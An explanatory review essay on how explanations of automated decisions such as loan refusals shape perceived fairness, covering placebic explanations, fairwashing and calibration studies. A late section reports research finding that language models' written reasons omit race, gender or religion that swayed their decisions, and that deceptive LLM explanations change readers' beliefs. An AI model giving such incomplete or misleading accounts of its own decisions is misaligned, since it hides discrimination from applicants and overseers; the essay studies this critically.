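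In the 2022 hiring experiment, explanations helped after a positive recommendation but not after a negative one. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that losers look hardest at the procedure, which implies that explanations should help them most. Henning and Langenbach's readers, by contrast, did respond to case-specific reasons for a refusal. *Rejected by an AI?* also describes earlier research in which rejected job applicants reacted better to a letter that explained why the successful candidate was more qualified. The suggested reason is that such a letter makes it harder for them to imagine having got the job.

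None of the explanations in the hiring experiment worked that way. The case-based explanation, for instance, showed only that the system had treated a similar candidate the same way. Most likely, an explanation helps someone who has lost if it gives them a good reason for losing. This fits the earlier finding, but no experiment described here has tested it by giving equally good reasons for favourable and unfavourable decisions.

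### Whether the outcome effect is an error

Wang and colleagues treat the effect of the outcome as a bias, and advise anyone who evaluates a system's fairness from user feedback to allow for it. The advice is sensible, but users who are influenced by the outcome aren't necessarily making a mistake, because a refusal can be evidence of unfairness.

Suppose that an applicant is equally unsure whether a lender's system is fair or unfair. A fair system would refuse 10% of qualified applicants and an unfair one would refuse 40%. The applicant is qualified, and the lender refuses the loan. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is unfair is now:

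P(unfair | refused) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

A qualified applicant is right to think worse of a lender's system after a refusal and somewhat better of it after an approval. Suppose the system would approve 90% of qualified applicants if it were fair and 60% if it were unfair. An applicant who initially sees a 50% chance that the system is unfair should raise that estimate to 80% after a refusal, or lower it to 40% after an approval.

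Now suppose that the applicant is unqualified, and that both systems refuse 90% of unqualified applicants. The two probabilities cancel out:

P(unfair | refused) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

This applicant learns nothing about fairness from the refusal, and should be as unsure as before.

Most applicants are somewhere in between, because they do not know exactly what the lender requires. The table gives the probability they should assign to unfairness, given how confident they were beforehand that they were qualified.

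| Confidence in being qualified | After a refusal | After an approval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 40% |
| 80% | 66% | 40% |
| 50% | 57% | 41% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

An applicant who was 50% confident of being qualified should lower that confidence to 22% after a refusal, but should hardly change their mind about whether the system is fair. A refusal is good evidence of unfairness only for someone who was already sure they were qualified.

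People are not good judges of their own qualifications. Choi and Chao note that people often overestimate what they contribute. An unqualified applicant who feels certain of being qualified will reason soundly from that false belief and conclude, after a refusal, that the system is 80% likely to be unfair. The refusal actually gives no reason to move from the initial estimate of 50%.

Evidence of this kind explains the 2024 hiring experiment well, where participants could see how good the candidate was and gave low ratings when the recommendation did not suit the candidate. It is a poor explanation for the topic allocations, because qualifications played no part in them and even a perfectly fair process has to disappoint some students when several want the same topic. If the unwelcome topics did cause the lower ratings, students rated the process, and even the way their lecturer had treated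 them, lower because they were disappointed.

The Mechanical Turk experiment is harder to classify. Before learning their results, 426 workers expected to pass and 153 expected to fail, and failing lowered the fairness ratings both groups gave. Workers who expected to fail because they thought their record was poor had no reason to blame the algorithm when they failed. If they had passed, they should have suspected a mistake. This suggests that part of the effect is self-interest. But some may have expected to fail because they thought the algorithm was biased against them. One woman over 54 wrote that her sex and age gave her "at least 2 disadvantages with this system", and a fail would have confirmed her suspicion. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people whether they thought they deserved to pass as well as whether they expected to.

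Even applicants who reason perfectly about their own results can do little to expose an unfair system. In the example, the unfair system approves 60% of qualified applicants, and each of them lowers their estimate of the probability that the system is unfair to 40%. The fair system refuses 10% of qualified applicants, who raise their estimate to 80%. Averaged over all qualified applicants, the estimate is 56% for the unfair system and 44% for the fair one. Among unqualified applicants, the average is the same for both systems.

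To judge fairness more accurately, applicants would need to know how the system treated other people. Starke and colleagues describe a study by Lee, Jain and colleagues in which explanations of the outcomes lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that a distribution was uneven. The man who was refused a $71,000 loan knows that he would have got it with a shorter term, but he doesn't know whether the lender applies the same limit to women with the same income.

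## Source credibility and explanations without content

The man with the $71,000 application cannot see how the lender treats other people, but he knows that it explained its decision to him. That explanation could improve his opinion in two ways. He might read that a term of 408 months would have got him the loan, find that reasonable, and think more highly of the decision. Or he might skim the details and think more highly of the lender just because it gave him reasons.

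The second effect depends on *source credibility*, which is how competent and honest a source seems to the person it informs. A lender that explains a refusal appears to know its reasons and to have nothing to hide. The applicant may then trust it on matters that the explanation doesn't cover, such as whether it treats women and men the same way. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) suggest in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that being willing to discuss a topic can make an adviser seem credible, even without a logical argument.

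This is a reasonable inference if unfair lenders are less willing to explain themselves. Suppose that 90% of fair lenders and 45% of unfair ones explain their refusals, and that the applicant initially sees a 50% chance that this lender is unfair. Receiving any explanation should lower his estimate to 33%, even before he reads it:

P(unfair | explained) = (0.5 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.33

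But US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan. If fair and unfair lenders all comply, receiving an explanation is no evidence of fairness, so his estimate should stay at 50% until he reads it.

### Credibility and trust in automated systems

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much its users trust it. Two papers by Donghee Shin illustrate why such correlations are hard to interpret. In *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance* (2021), Shin studied services that recommend news articles. Explanations of the recommendations were associated with greater trust, and "causability", which is how well users can understand the explanations, was associated with emotional confidence. In *How do people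 judge the credibility of algorithmic sources?* (2021), Shin treats trust and understanding of algorithms as two of the things that determine how credible people find a chatbot's information.

Trust is a result of explanations in one of Shin's papers and a cause of credibility in the other. Both could be right. But the abstracts describe links between people's perceptions, and neither mentions assigning explanations at random. Such links are evidence that explanations and trust go together, but not that explaining a recommendation makes people trust it, because people who already trust a service may judge its explanations more kindly.

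Chen and Sundar (2023) did use random assignment, in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* They told 430 people about a fictitious system that reads emotions from faces, and showed them a sample of the labelled photographs that had supposedly trained it. For some participants every label was right, and for others half were wrong. Participants rated how credible the data seemed. A third then saw the system classify two white and two Black faces correctly, a third saw it get both white faces right and both Black faces wrong, and the rest saw no results.

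The table gives the researchers' estimates of *cognitive trust*, meaning confidence in the system's competence and reliability, on a seven-point scale.

| Credibility of the training data | No results shown | Unbiased results | Biased results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.37 | 4.61 | 3.53 |
| Medium | 4.87 | 5.37 | 3.62 |
| High | 5.62 | 5.75 | 3.66 |

When participants had seen no results, those who found the data credible had far more cognitive trust in the system than those who did not. After biased results, credibility made almost no difference to cognitive trust. This is encouraging, since it suggests that visible discrimination outweighs a good reputation. But even after biased results, participants who found the data credible felt more warmly towards the system and were more willing to follow its advice. Chen and Sundar suggest that some may have taken the errors for a one-off, because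 they saw only four faces.

The researchers randomly assigned the labels but not participants' opinions of them, so the evidence that credibility affects trust is still partly correlational. The sample of labels also gave participants real information about the system, so they had some reason to let it affect their trust. A refused applicant is most like the participants who saw no results, and credibility mattered most in that group.

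### The copying machine

A *placebic explanation* has the form of a reason but adds no information, like the daycare letter that told a mother only that the authority follows the applicable regulations. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) introduced the idea and reported the best-known experiment on it. Experimenters approached 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

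| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Placebic: "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| Real: "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The placebic reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. The small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each, so the rise from 60% to 93% means 14 people agreed instead of nine. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypotheses.

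Langer and colleagues explain the result by habit. They think people follow a learned script of granting a small favour when the request comes with a reason, without checking whether the reason makes sense. When the favour is bigger, they start to pay attention and the placebic reason stops working. Source credibility is a different mechanism, because it requires people to form an opinion of whoever is giving the reason. The loan applicant has a lot at stake, so a placebic explanation should do little for him if it works only by habit. But if it works by making the lender seem honest, it might impress him even if he reads his letter carefully.

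Folkes (1984) used the same method in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* and found that people do listen to reasons. In the first of four studies, people were less likely to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick". Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original results. In both, reasons within the asker's control, such as not wanting to wait, got less compliance than the original requests had. Benassi and colleagues (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, reproduced the pattern of compliance but dispute that it shows mindlessness. Someone could notice that "because I have to make copies" is an odd thing to say and still let a stranger copy five pages.

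Henning and Langenbach's participants responded to a placebic letter even though it concerned something as important as a daycare place. But the place was not for their own child, so they may have read the letter as casually as people listen to a stranger at a copying machine. A parent who had actually lost the place might have been less forgiving.

### Placebic explanations from software

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested placebic explanations in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty Germans with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones and ten saw real ones. When the app asked for personal details, for example, the placebic explanation was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."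 The real explanation was that the algorithm would use the details to work out the mother's calorie and nutritional needs and build a plan around her goal. For lunch, the app recommended a salad, the food the mother liked least.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that the scope and content of the explanations were just right | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
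| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Groups of ten are too small to establish much, and Eiband and colleagues describe their results without testing them statistically. If explanations had no effect on the choice of lunch, a gap as large as 0 against 4 would still occur about 9% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The match between the placebic and real groups is even weaker evidence, because with four out of ten in each, the true rates could differ by about 40 percentage points in either direction.

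The placebic version also had some content. Users were told that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason given is placebic, but the promise of the best result is a claim about the salad. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that claim.

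The stakes were also very low, since a bad choice meant only that an imaginary mother would dislike her lunch. Eiband and colleagues chose a low-risk task to match Langer's small favour. They warn that the results may not apply to other systems, such as those that recommend financial products, and they want the experiment repeated with risky decisions. They also propose comparing real explanations with placebic ones, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of getting an explanation at all.

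Shymanski and colleagues have since made that comparison in two larger experiments. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), 189 Americans practised choosing the best age for fictitious people to claim Social Security, the US state pension. The software gave the right answer after each attempt. One group also got a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group got a placebic one, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run, and a third group got none. Everyone then took a test without help. The average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none.

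People were as satisfied with the software when its explanations were placebic as when they were useful, although only the useful ones had taught them anything. But placebic explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice session than no explanations did, which the researchers had expected. In their earlier experiment, in which software taught people chess tactics, the 96 people who answered the survey were about equally satisfied whether they had received useful explanations, placebic ones or none. In both experiments people failed to tell useful explanations from placebic ones, but there was no sign that placebic ones had made them more satisfied.

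The results in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) are closer to Eiband's. Participants judged the size of a model's error using the model's inputs and figures for how much each input had counted. Some also received a written explanation, either of the case they were judging or of a different one. Average confidence was 3.81 with no written explanation, 3.90 with one for the wrong case and 3.95 with one for the right case. The increase for the wrong case narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Accuracy was 45%, 46% and 48%, with no significant differences. The wrong-case explanations did have content, but it was useless for the case being judged.

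### Explanations that people can see are wrong

If any explanation made a system more credible, a nonsensical one would too. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested this in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. Participants decided whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with an automated system's verdicts. Some saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the system (a *faithful* explanation) or words picked at random. The table shows the average trust that 286 people reported.

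| System's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The system's accuracy affected trust more than either kind of explanation did, and explanations never raised trust. Explanations that used random words lowered trust in the system with 76% accuracy, and both kinds of explanation lowered trust in the most accurate system.

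People's behavior didn't match the trust they reported. Papenmeier and colleagues also counted how often people gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one. With the most accurate system, people did this in 36% of possible cases when they saw faithful explanations, 17% when they saw random words and 6% when they saw no explanation. The group that reported the most trust therefore relied on the system least. But the system was so accurate that each person had only about one chance to be misled, so these percentages are very unreliable.

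In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students watch a simulated system label 40 pictures as cats or dogs. Some students saw boxes around the parts of each picture that had supposedly determined its label. The boxes marked either sensible features, such as ears and snouts, or background and nondescript patches of fur. Students who saw boxes around background and fur underestimated the system's accuracy. Those who saw boxes around sensible features did not rate the system as more accurate than students who saw no boxes.

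Nourani and colleagues call the second kind meaningless, but these explanations do have content, unlike "because I have to make copies". A system that recognises dogs by the grass behind them may well fail on a dog indoors, so the students had good reason to doubt it. Random highlighted words also give people something to disagree with, whereas a sentence about the applicable regulations doesn't. This may be why such a sentence can raise ratings when an absurd explanation lowers them.

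In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but had nothing to do with how the system worked. Eighty people guessed whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, then saw predictions from an AI that was right half the time. Forty of them also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Seven people in this group changed at least one answer to match the AI's, compared with ten of the 40 who saw no explanations.

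Even so, the group with explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people completed that questionnaire, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them plausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no information about. The study gives no evidence that bogus explanations make people follow a system, but participants had already committed to an answer, and few in either group were willing to change it.

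People moved much more in *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), by Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues. They asked 300 Americans how sure they were that ten health claims were true or false, and then gave them an AI's verdict. Averaged over the ten claims, 58% of people moved towards the verdict when it came with no explanation. A vague, irrelevant or contradictory explanation raised this only to 60%, while a plausible one raised it to 69%. Half the verdicts were wrong. The majority had started with the right answer on three of those claims, and it switched to the wrong answer on all three when the verdict came with a plausible explanation. How far people moved was only weakly related to how much they said they trusted the system.

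### From trust to fairness

None of these experiments with software was designed to measure perceived fairness. Papenmeier, Eiband and Spillner and their colleagues asked about trust, Nourani and colleagues about accuracy, and Shymanski and colleagues about satisfaction. Langer and colleagues only recorded whether people gave way. Chen and Sundar asked whether their system was racially biased, but only to check that participants had noticed the bias. On average, people who had seen it fail on both Black faces rated its bias at 4.07 out of 7, barely above the midpoint.

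How much people trust a system can easily differ from how fair they think it is. A woman might trust a lender to predict accurately who will repay, and still think it unfair that the lender counts her sex against her. A lottery for loans would treat everyone alike, but nobody would trust it to pick the people who will repay. An explanation that makes a lender seem competent therefore gives people a reason to trust its predictions, but much less reason to think its decisions fair. An explanation that makes the lender seem honest is more relevant to fairness, since an honest lender would be less likely to hide discrimination. Most of the trust questions in these experiments concern whether a system is reliable, competent or helpful, so a rise in those ratings is weak evidence that perceived fairness would also rise.

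*Beyond Satisfaction*, by Shymanski and colleagues, describes two studies that provide a little direct evidence. In a study by Lee and colleagues of human and AI moderators of online comments, placebic explanations made the human moderators seem less biased, but not the AI ones. In an experiment by Bingjie Liu, placebic explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had given them. Source credibility could explain both results, because a person who gives a reason has chosen to do so, which seems considerate, whereas a program produces whatever text its designers told it to.

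Henning and Langenbach's results fit this only partly. Their placebic letters also raised the ratings of automated decisions, though slightly less than the ratings of human decisions. But all the letters came from a public authority, so readers may have credited the authority for explaining even when a machine had made the decision.

Their figures also give a rough idea of how much of an explanation's effect comes from its form. If a case-specific reason gets the same boost as a placebic one just for being a reason, that boost makes up about half of its total effect for human decisions and a quarter for automated ones. The rest comes from what the letter told people. Readers couldn't check whether it was true, so an authority could probably have made its automated decisions seem just as fair by making up specific reasons.

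## Misleading explanations of unfair systems

A lender can mislead an applicant with a true explanation as well as a made-up one. Suppose the lender's system penalizes women for their sex. It refuses a woman who asks for a 480-month loan but would have approved a man with the same record.

The lender could give her a false explanation, such as that her income was too low, when a higher income would have made no difference. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group and tells a refused applicant that twice the income would have got them the loan. Applicants who believe this lose the chance to contest the real reason.

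Or the lender could tell her, truthfully but selectively, that it would have approved a term of 408 months or less. She can act on this, but she will probably conclude that the problem was the length of the loan and had nothing to do with her sex.

The lender could also send her that second letter without meaning to hide anything. Its staff may not know that the system uses sex, and they may have set their software to report only changes that applicants can make. Her belief about the system would still be as wrong as if the lender had meant to deceive her.

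### Why a close match can name the wrong features

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how far false explanations can change people's minds. They recruited 47 law students with some knowledge of bail decisions, though the paper calls them domain experts. The students marked which of 37 facts about defendants a system should use to predict who would flee or reoffend. They objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the system to use previous time in jail and missed court dates.

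Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a system that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. One of its rules classified an African American man who did not pay rent as risky. They also produced three explanations of the system, each of which matched its decisions at least 97% of the time. Each of 41 students saw either the system's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

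| What the students saw | Mentioned race and gender | Mentioned jail and missed court dates | Would trust the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

With about ten students per group, the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The students' comments confirmed that race and gender had mostly determined whether they trusted the system. They trusted it even though the researchers had told them that the explanations showed only correlations. The question was about trust, but an objection to the use of race and gender is largely an objection about fairness, so this is better evidence about perceived fairness than most trust experiments.

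Researchers call the share of decisions that an explanation predicts correctly its *fidelity*:

fidelity = matching decisions / all decisions

An explanation can have high fidelity and still be wrong, because features are correlated. In a made-up example, 500 men and 500 women apply to a lender that approves every man and refuses every woman. Of these applicants, 480 women and 20 men work part-time, and the rest work full-time. The lender explains that it approves people who work full-time. This explanation matches its decisions on 480 men and 480 women, so its fidelity is 960/1,000, or 96%, although the system doesn't use working hours.

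Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that fidelity can reach 100% when the two features are perfectly correlated. More generally, a misleading explanation can match the system closely whenever the other features together reveal the one that the lender wants to leave out. In the example, the 40 mismatches show that the lender decided by gender, because they are 20 women who work full-time and were refused and 20 men who work part-time and were approved. Someone who saw only the overall fidelity of 96% would miss this.

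### Fairwashing

The lender's explanation about working hours does not hide the fact that women get far fewer approvals than men. An explanation could go further and make the approval rates look equal too. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that this is often possible. They define fairwashing as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". Using data on incomes and on reoffending, they found short lists of rules that closely matched an unfair system's decisions but came much nearer to demographic parity than the system did. They also point out that regulations requiring an explanation do not specify what makes one valid, which leaves a legal loophole.

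An explanation can hide a gap between groups and still match most of a system's decisions. Suppose a lender approves 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of ten percentage points. An explanation that predicts 275 approvals in each group shows no gap, but it can differ from the lender's decisions on as few as 25 men and 25 women, which gives it a fidelity of 95%. If one group is much smaller than the other, the same number of mismatches can hide a larger gap.

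In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the exercise with four datasets and four fairness criteria. They looked for explanations with less than half the system's measured unfairness. The best had fidelity above 96% for bank marketing, 92% for incomes, 90% for credit card defaults and 81% for reoffending. In the credit data, the systems' rates for men and women differed by only two or three points to begin with, so that result is less alarming than it seems. For reoffending, the racial gap was 24 to 28 points, and hiding half of it reduced fidelity more.

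Aïvodji and colleagues found that an auditor can't reliably catch a fairwashed explanation by trying it on new applicants or by waiting until the lender updates its system. Explanations fitted to one set of people matched the decisions about other people almost as well. One explanation that matched an income model's decisions 95% of the time matched those of three other models between 93% and 95% of the time. The researchers suggest calculating how fair or unfair explanations with a given level of fidelity can make a system look. If the range is wide, a fair-looking explanation is poor evidence that the system is fair.

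These experiments had no human participants, so they show that flattering explanations exist, but not that anyone believes them. Lakkaraju and Bastani's study with students provides some evidence that people do believe them.

### The explanation that draws the fewest complaints

A lender can end up with a flattering explanation without seeking one. John-Mathews (2021) argues in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* that ordinary product testing can have this result. Companies try several explanations on users and keep the one users like best, and users will dislike an explanation that reveals discrimination.

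John-Mathews tested this with 800 people, who imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. Half judged a sexist decision. They received the record of a real woman whom the algorithm refused but would have accepted if she had been a man, and they learned that gender was one of seven facts it used. For the other half, the algorithm did not use gender. Each half had four groups of about 100, which received different explanations. The table shows how people reacted to the sexist decision. The fairness ratings appear to run from 1 to 5.

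| Explanation | Fairness rating | Made a critical comment | Wanted to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 55% | 58% |
| Table of points for each fact | 3.45 | 51% | 55% |
| Chart of how much each fact counted | 3.3 | 55% | 66% |
| Changes that would have got the loan | 3.45 | 38% | 37% |

The last explanation told people that the bank would have accepted them if they had repaid in under 12 months or, oddly, if they had borrowed over €3,000. This was accurate but did not mention gender. Critical comments fell from 55% to 38%, the only statistically significant difference from giving no explanation. A company that wanted less criticism would choose this explanation, even if nobody there knew that the algorithm was sexist.

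People complained less, perhaps because the explanation turned their attention to what they could do next, but they did not rate the decision as any fairer. A lender that counted only complaints would conclude that its explanations were working well, and a researcher who measured only perceived fairness would find no effect.

John-Mathews considers having companies test how well their explanations expose unethical decisions. But the same explanation exposes discrimination to some people and not to others. Among people who saw the points or the chart, 78% of those with higher education wanted to contest the sexist decision and 47% the other one, compared with 36% and 32% of those without higher education. A system that relied on applicants to notice discrimination would therefore protect less educated people least. Companies would have to test explanations on many kinds of people. As an alternative,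 John-Mathews suggests that regulators set a standard that auditors can check without asking users.

### What one applicant can detect

Better education would not help an applicant whose lender is determined to lie. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a lender to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. Someone told that they were refused for wearing white shoes can check the colour of their shoes, but not whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

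The refused woman is in the same position. She can confirm that she asked for 480 months and that the lender refused her. But for any refusal, half of all the possible rules that ignore sex would give the same result, since each rule must either approve or refuse the applicant. The lender can present one of these rules instead of the one it used. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that a single explanation can never prove that a decision was free of discrimination.

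Comparing the explanations given to two applicants can expose a lie. If a lender refuses a woman a loan because 480 months is too long, then approves a 480-month loan for a man with an otherwise identical record, the length of the loan cannot have been the real reason for refusing her. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. They prove that a discriminating system always has at least one such pair, but finding it can take a long time.

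They trained 30 models on German credit data and replaced the sensitive facts in each person's record with someone else's. Replacing employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign status all at once changed 4.25% of decisions. Replacing only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They estimate that someone would need to compare 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident that a system did not discriminate. A standard calculation from the same rates gives roughly 110 and 1,700, which is still far more than an applicant could manage.

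The numbers are high partly because these models made little use of the sensitive facts. If sex changed one decision in five, 21 comparisons would give a 99% chance of catching the lender. A consumer group could make that many, though a lender can make this harder by limiting how many applications it accepts from one source.

### Comparison, audits and readable models

Comparing explanations also works when the person judging the system can choose what to compare. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more law students ask questions about the bail system, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the system. The sample is tiny, and the students needed a tool that gave truthful answers, which a dishonest lender would not provide.

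Outside auditors who have a record of the lender's decisions can compare the approval rates of men and women directly, without relying on the lender's explanation. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 175 articles, notes that some researchers think fairness audits do not need explanations at all. Fairwashing mainly threatens auditors who accept an explanation in place of the decisions. But the lender may refuse them access unless the law compels it, and auditors still have to choose a criterion of fairness.

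The most thorough response is to use models that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a table of points. Deck and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that explanations added to a complex model afterwards are bound to be unfaithful to it. With a readable model, the rules are the explanation. The bail experiment supports this approach, since nearly all the students who read the system's actual rules rejected it.

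Those rules mentioned race openly, though. A readable model that used postcodes instead of race might have looked harmless. Applicants would also have to trust that the lender uses the model it publishes.

People may also criticise an unfair system without rating it as less fair. John-Mathews's table of points gave men 39 points and women 37. More people criticised it than criticised a table without gender (51% against 35%), but the fairness ratings did not differ significantly. This is a weak test of readable models, because participants learned that they had scored 201 points and needed 210, so two more points would not have got them the loan. They could reasonably have thought that sexism made no difference to their own case.

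### Reasons written by language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can easily produce convincing explanations. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate how true 20 news headlines were. Participants then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. Some verdicts were wrong, and their explanations argued for the false conclusion. These misleading explanations changed people's beliefs more than wrong verdicts alone or honest explanations did.

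People found explanations less credible when the reasons did not support the verdict, so Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot bad arguments. Such teaching would not help the woman who learned that a term of 408 months would have got her the loan, because that explanation has no flaw in its logic. The experiment also concerned claims about the world, which readers may already know something about, while a loan applicant knows much less about the lender's system.

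A lender can use fixed rules to make its decisions and a language model only to write its letters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that a letter can then be faithful to the rules and still leave the applicant with no way to change the result. Suppose the rules refuse anyone whose loan term is too long or whose income is too low, and an applicant fails on both counts. A letter that mentions only the term would be true, but it would mislead him even though the lender had nothing to hide, because shortening the loan would not get him approved.

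The risk to fairness is greater when the model both makes the decision and explains it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the model's answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. Omissions are especially hard for an applicant to notice, because every reason given may have influenced the decision.

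In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) looked for such omissions in hiring. They gave language models résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender, such as the name, and told them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

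None of the written reasons that Karvonen and Marks examined mentioned race or gender. They looked closely at 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's race or gender had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and found no mention there either. An employer could copy these reasons into a rejection letter in good faith, and a rejected white man would not know that his race or sex had counted against him.

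In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) extended the search to loans and university admissions, testing seven models. They changed one attribute of an application at a time and checked whether the decision changed. They called an influence hidden if it was statistically significant and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in the rejected application and as outweighed by other strengths in the approved one. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

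In hiring, six of the seven models cited Spanish-language ability too often for it to count as a hidden influence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers help people predict what the models will do in other cases. On income data, seriously misleading explanations were no more common than usual when race, sex or age was involved. This suggests that models have no special tendency to leave out protected characteristics. It is compatible with the hiring results, because models can still leave out whatever influenced a particular decision.

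One likely reason is that a model cannot consult a record of how it made its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that models generate explanations by the same process as their answers, without access to information about how that process works. The omissions can therefore occur without the model or the company that uses it intending to deceive anyone.

Most of the models tested in these two bias studies date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Arcuschin and colleagues' method will still work on newer models, because it requires only submitting applications and reading the replies. A regulator could test a lender's system this way without seeing inside it, but applicants could not, because each receives only one letter, and the reasons in it may look sensible.

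## What calibrated fairness perceptions are and how to measure them

Under Schoeffer and Kuehl's standard of calibrated perceptions, a good explanation helps people assess a system's fairness correctly. A lender that instead keeps whichever explanation its applicants like best may end up with one that hides discrimination.

Researchers could not apply this standard in most earlier studies because they had usually asked about a system someone else had built or an imaginary one, and had not varied how fair it was. Schoeffer and Kuehl consider it highly undesirable for an explanation to raise fairness ratings whether or not the system is fair, and they see this as a potential sign that the explanation is too persuasive.

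### The planned experiment

Schoeffer and Kuehl designed an experiment to find out which explanations meet their standard. Participants would read about several people whose loan applications an automated system had refused. A random half would get a fair system and the other half an unfair one. Each participant would see one of four kinds of explanation (input influence, sensitivity, case-based or demographic), giving eight groups in a 2 × 4 design. A control group would learn only that the system had refused the loan. Everyone would then rate the system on all four dimensions of fairness.

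Dodge and colleagues had already varied a system's fairness in a 2019 experiment, but Schoeffer and Kuehl wanted to address three of its limitations. The experiment concerned predictions of reoffending, which laypeople may find harder to relate to than loans, covered only two specific notions of fairness, and measured perceived fairness with a single question.

They also planned to check that participants accepted the definition of fairness behind the two systems, because someone who sees nothing wrong with unequal approval rates isn't mistaken in rating the unfair system highly. They expected the most useful kind of explanation to depend on how a system was unfair, so they wanted to repeat the experiment with other fairness criteria, such as treating similar people similarly. Building a fair system is less straightforward under that criterion than under demographic parity.

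Schoeffer and Kuehl planned a pilot followed by a main study, but they seem never to have published the main study. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where both worked, lists Schoeffer's publications up to 2025, including the proposal but not the main study. The University of Groningen's list, which runs to June 2025, doesn't include the main study either. Schoeffer's dissertation, which uses the German spelling of his name, is based on three other online experiments. Two measured perceived fairness without varying the system's fairness, and the third was about decision-makers.

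Researchers have continued to pursue calibration since the experiment. Schöffer (2023) treats it as essential in the dissertation *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making*, because researchers cannot meaningfully evaluate an explanation using people who merely believe they can judge fairness. Lindermayr and colleagues also want their framework to support "well-calibrated fairness judgments by those affected".

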